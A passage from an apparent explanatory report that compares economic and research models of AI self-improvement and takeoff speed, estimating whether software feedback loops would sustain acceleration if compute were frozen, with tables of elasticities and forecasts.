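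A freeze on compute would therefore remove the two feedback loops Forethought is most confident in. It would do little to a takeoff lasting a few months, because neither loop would have had time to take effect. In a longer takeoff, it could determine whether progress accelerates or stagnates. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a rapid software explosion slows after a roughly 1,000-fold gain, and a slower explosion driven by chips follows later.

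The estimates of room for growth are much less certain than those of the delays. For software, Forethought assumes that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 FLOP to train, compared with about 10^24 for a person's learning. That gap accounts for five of the twelve factors of ten in its estimate of room for growth. The other seven are a guess at how far learning could improve beyond the human brain.

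### A condition made of three elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition for acceleration in terms of quantities that AI companies could measure. With compute fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be 3-fold a year, which makes the return about 1.
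- The response of research to capability is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They call it ε and have almost no direct evidence for it.
- The response of capability to algorithms is 6.5, the slope used throughout the earlier sections.

The condition becomes 1 × ε × 6.5 > 1, so ε must exceed about 0.15. That means each ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15%. Algorithms that are 1% better add 0.065 ECI points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, those 0.065 points raise it by about 1%, which is just enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next 1% improvement.

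To see whether AI has reached this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three elasticities 0.56. On these figures, AI speeds up research, but the speed-up would not sustain itself if compute stayed fixed.

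### How easily the answer changes

The result depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anson Ho's estimate of 10-fold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives 3-fold a year from better training algorithms and another 3-fold, by Anthropic's informal estimate, from improvements after pretraining, which multiply to 9-fold. If software improves 10-fold a year and research effort still grows 3-fold, the return to research rises from 1 to 2.1. The threshold then falls from 15% to about 7% per point, below the observed 9%. Cunningham and colleagues don't make this calculation, but their condition would already hold on these inputs.

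But by the earlier calculation, a 10-fold improvement in software would explain all of the best score's recent rise of about 14 points a year, so compute would have contributed nothing.

The product of the first and third elasticities equals the ECI points that software adds each year divided by the growth rate of research effort, so the threshold depends directly on software's share of past progress.

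| Assumption about software | ECI points a year from software | Required rise in research effort per point | Required productivity gain over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves 3-fold a year | 7 | 15% | 12-fold |
| Improves 10-fold a year | 15 | 7% | 3.2-fold |
| Supplied half of the recent 14 points a year | 7 | 16% | 12-fold |
| Supplied all of the recent 14 points a year | 14 | 8% | 3.5-fold |

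The reported fourfold gain is far too small if compute accounted for about half of recent progress, and is enough only if software accounted for nearly all of it.

The fourfold figure is also probably too high. It comes from staff describing their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely an overestimate. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which is 2–4% per point. Research effort also rises by a smaller factor than people's productivity, because research needs compute too. If labour supplies a third of the effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises the total only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

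But an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the latest five points, for example, the current figure would be about 14% per point, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Crossing the threshold might also bring only a temporary spurt, because AI may be much better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose two processes each take half of the compute in a training run and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes the whole run 1.8 times as efficient, and making it 100 times as efficient makes the whole run only 1.98 times as efficient. The spurt ends unless AI learns to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a narrower acceleration, in which AI gets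 rapidly better at optimising algorithms but not at most other work.

### When revenue buys compute

All of these calculations hold compute fixed, but better AI also earns more revenue, which companies can spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop using a framework from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, an April 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Davidson, Houlden, Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek. Revenue buys training compute, which makes models more capable directly, and compute to run experiments and AI researchers, which improves algorithms. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining when these two contributions and the research loop add up to more than 1.

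Cunningham and colleagues don't put numbers on this version, but their other figures can illustrate it. Each year, AI companies' revenue has grown about 3-fold and the best ECI score has risen 14 points. If better AI caused all of that growth, each point raised revenue by about 8%. The illustration also assumes that compute grows at the same rate as revenue and makes up two-thirds of research spending.

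| Loop | Strength if better AI caused all revenue growth | Strength if it caused half |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves algorithms | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Revenue buys training compute | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Revenue buys compute for research | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Total | 1.41 | 0.98 |

On these assumptions, a loop that would fade by itself could end up near the threshold or well above it when growing compute is included. The evidence is weak, since some revenue growth comes from customers adopting existing AI, and companies have paid for much of their compute with investors' money. The illustration also doesn't account for speed. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loop out of their calibration partly because it is slower, so it matters much more for a takeoff lasting years than for one lasting months.

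### Capability and efficiency as separate requirements

Tadepalli requires two things to rise fast enough for a software intelligence explosion: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the amount of research each unit of compute produces on those tasks. The share has to rise because more AI researchers can't make up for tasks that AI is unable to do. If only the share rises, the same AI labour has to cover more tasks.

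Each requirement has its own version of r, and both have to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, compared with 2.4-fold growth in research staff. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth factor by that of the second gives an r of 1.07 for efficiency.

For capability, he starts with METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes with a 50% success rate. He uses the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests to calculate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to compute, and arrives at 3.45.

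Both central estimates meet their requirements, but the one for efficiency only barely does. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both requirements held in 49% of the draws, though he warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws, and uncertainty about its growth rate mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

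The model leaves out compute for training and experiments, AI with better research judgement than any person, and the full automation of research. Accounting for compute shortages would probably make an explosion look less likely, while including the other two would make it look more likely.

The result is also hard to apply to a compute freeze because Tadepalli measures efficiency and time horizons over years in which compute was growing fast, and that growth may have produced some of the progress he credits to software. One of the four estimates behind his efficiency figure counts only innovations that work equally well at every scale. It gives growth of 0.09 log points a year, which would put the return at about 0.1 instead of 1.07. That growth estimate is probably too low, since it comes from small training runs, leaves out better data and doesn't measure the cost of running models. But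 it shows how much the answer could change if most software progress needs scale.

### Why a stronger software loop makes hardware matter more

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) separates the pace of progress from the strength of the feedback. He measures that strength as a ratio. The numerator is how much each improvement in AI raises later research productivity, after losses to testing, training and deployment, and the denominator is how quickly research gets harder. Improvements build on each other when the ratio exceeds 1. In the simplest version of his model, more compute speeds up progress without changing the ratio.

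Hardware can still limit how fast capabilities rise. In Burtsev's scenarios, which use illustrative values, going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback, 11.8 years with moderate feedback and under six months with strong feedback. Burtsev then supposes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI. In one case, developers start with twice the compute that human-level AI needs, so they need another 50-fold increase, which would take about 3.3 years at the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year.

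Waiting for those chips would add nothing to the 11.8-year takeoff, but it would stretch the six-month one to more than three years. So the faster software could improve, the more likely hardware is to limit the speed of the takeoff. However, better algorithms could also cut the compute requirement enough for superintelligence to run on existing chips, and then software would determine the speed. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would need, and the conclusion depends on whether the requirement is a 100-fold increase or a twofold one.

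### What current measurements can distinguish

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up about 1.9-fold fits nearly all of these models, because in each of them AI speeds up research at first, whether or not the acceleration later sustains itself. Burtsev notes that a loop just above the threshold can initially look like ordinary acceleration, and that a loop well below it can produce fast progress. A better test would be whether each further ECI point raises the pace of research by more than the last.

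The test would also have to account for growing inputs, such as OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute going to internal coding. Other evidence shows that AI is doing more of the work, but not how much faster models improve as a result. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also report that an April 2026 model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

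Anthropic has begun to measure automation more directly. According to Tadepalli, the company's researchers sorted its model-development work into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time it takes. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February, although its own models made the ratings. In Tadepalli's model, AI that could do 26% of tasks would raise research output at most 2.2-fold, however many copies a company ran. The earlier calculation from METR's result implies a roughly threefold speed-up in software progress. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless AI also helps substantially with tasks it doesn't lead, or labour can replace missing skills more easily than Tadepalli assumes.

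### The models with compute frozen

The forecasts below are not equally independent. Several share authors, and most estimate software progress from the same few studies.

| Model | What can grow | What happens to takeoff speed if compute is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-centric model, as in the *Takeoff speeds report* | Compute, software and automation | The takeoff takes about 46% longer in the example above, or more if software slows too |
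| Whitfill and colleagues' compute-first model | Compute, and algorithms through experiments | Progress slows towards zero |
| Eth and Davidson | Software | Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and their range is 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Software | There is about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in less than one |
| Forethought's three loops | Software, chip design and chip production | The chance of eventual acceleration falls from 90% to 50% |
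| Cunningham and colleagues | Software, plus compute in the economic version | Progress speeds up at first, then slows, unless software supplied nearly all past gains |
| Tadepalli | The share of tasks AI can do, and its efficiency | Progress accelerates in 49% of draws, with no allowance for a shortage of experiments |
| Burtsev | Software, with compute as an upper limit | The feedback is as strong as before, but AI can't exceed what existing hardware can run |
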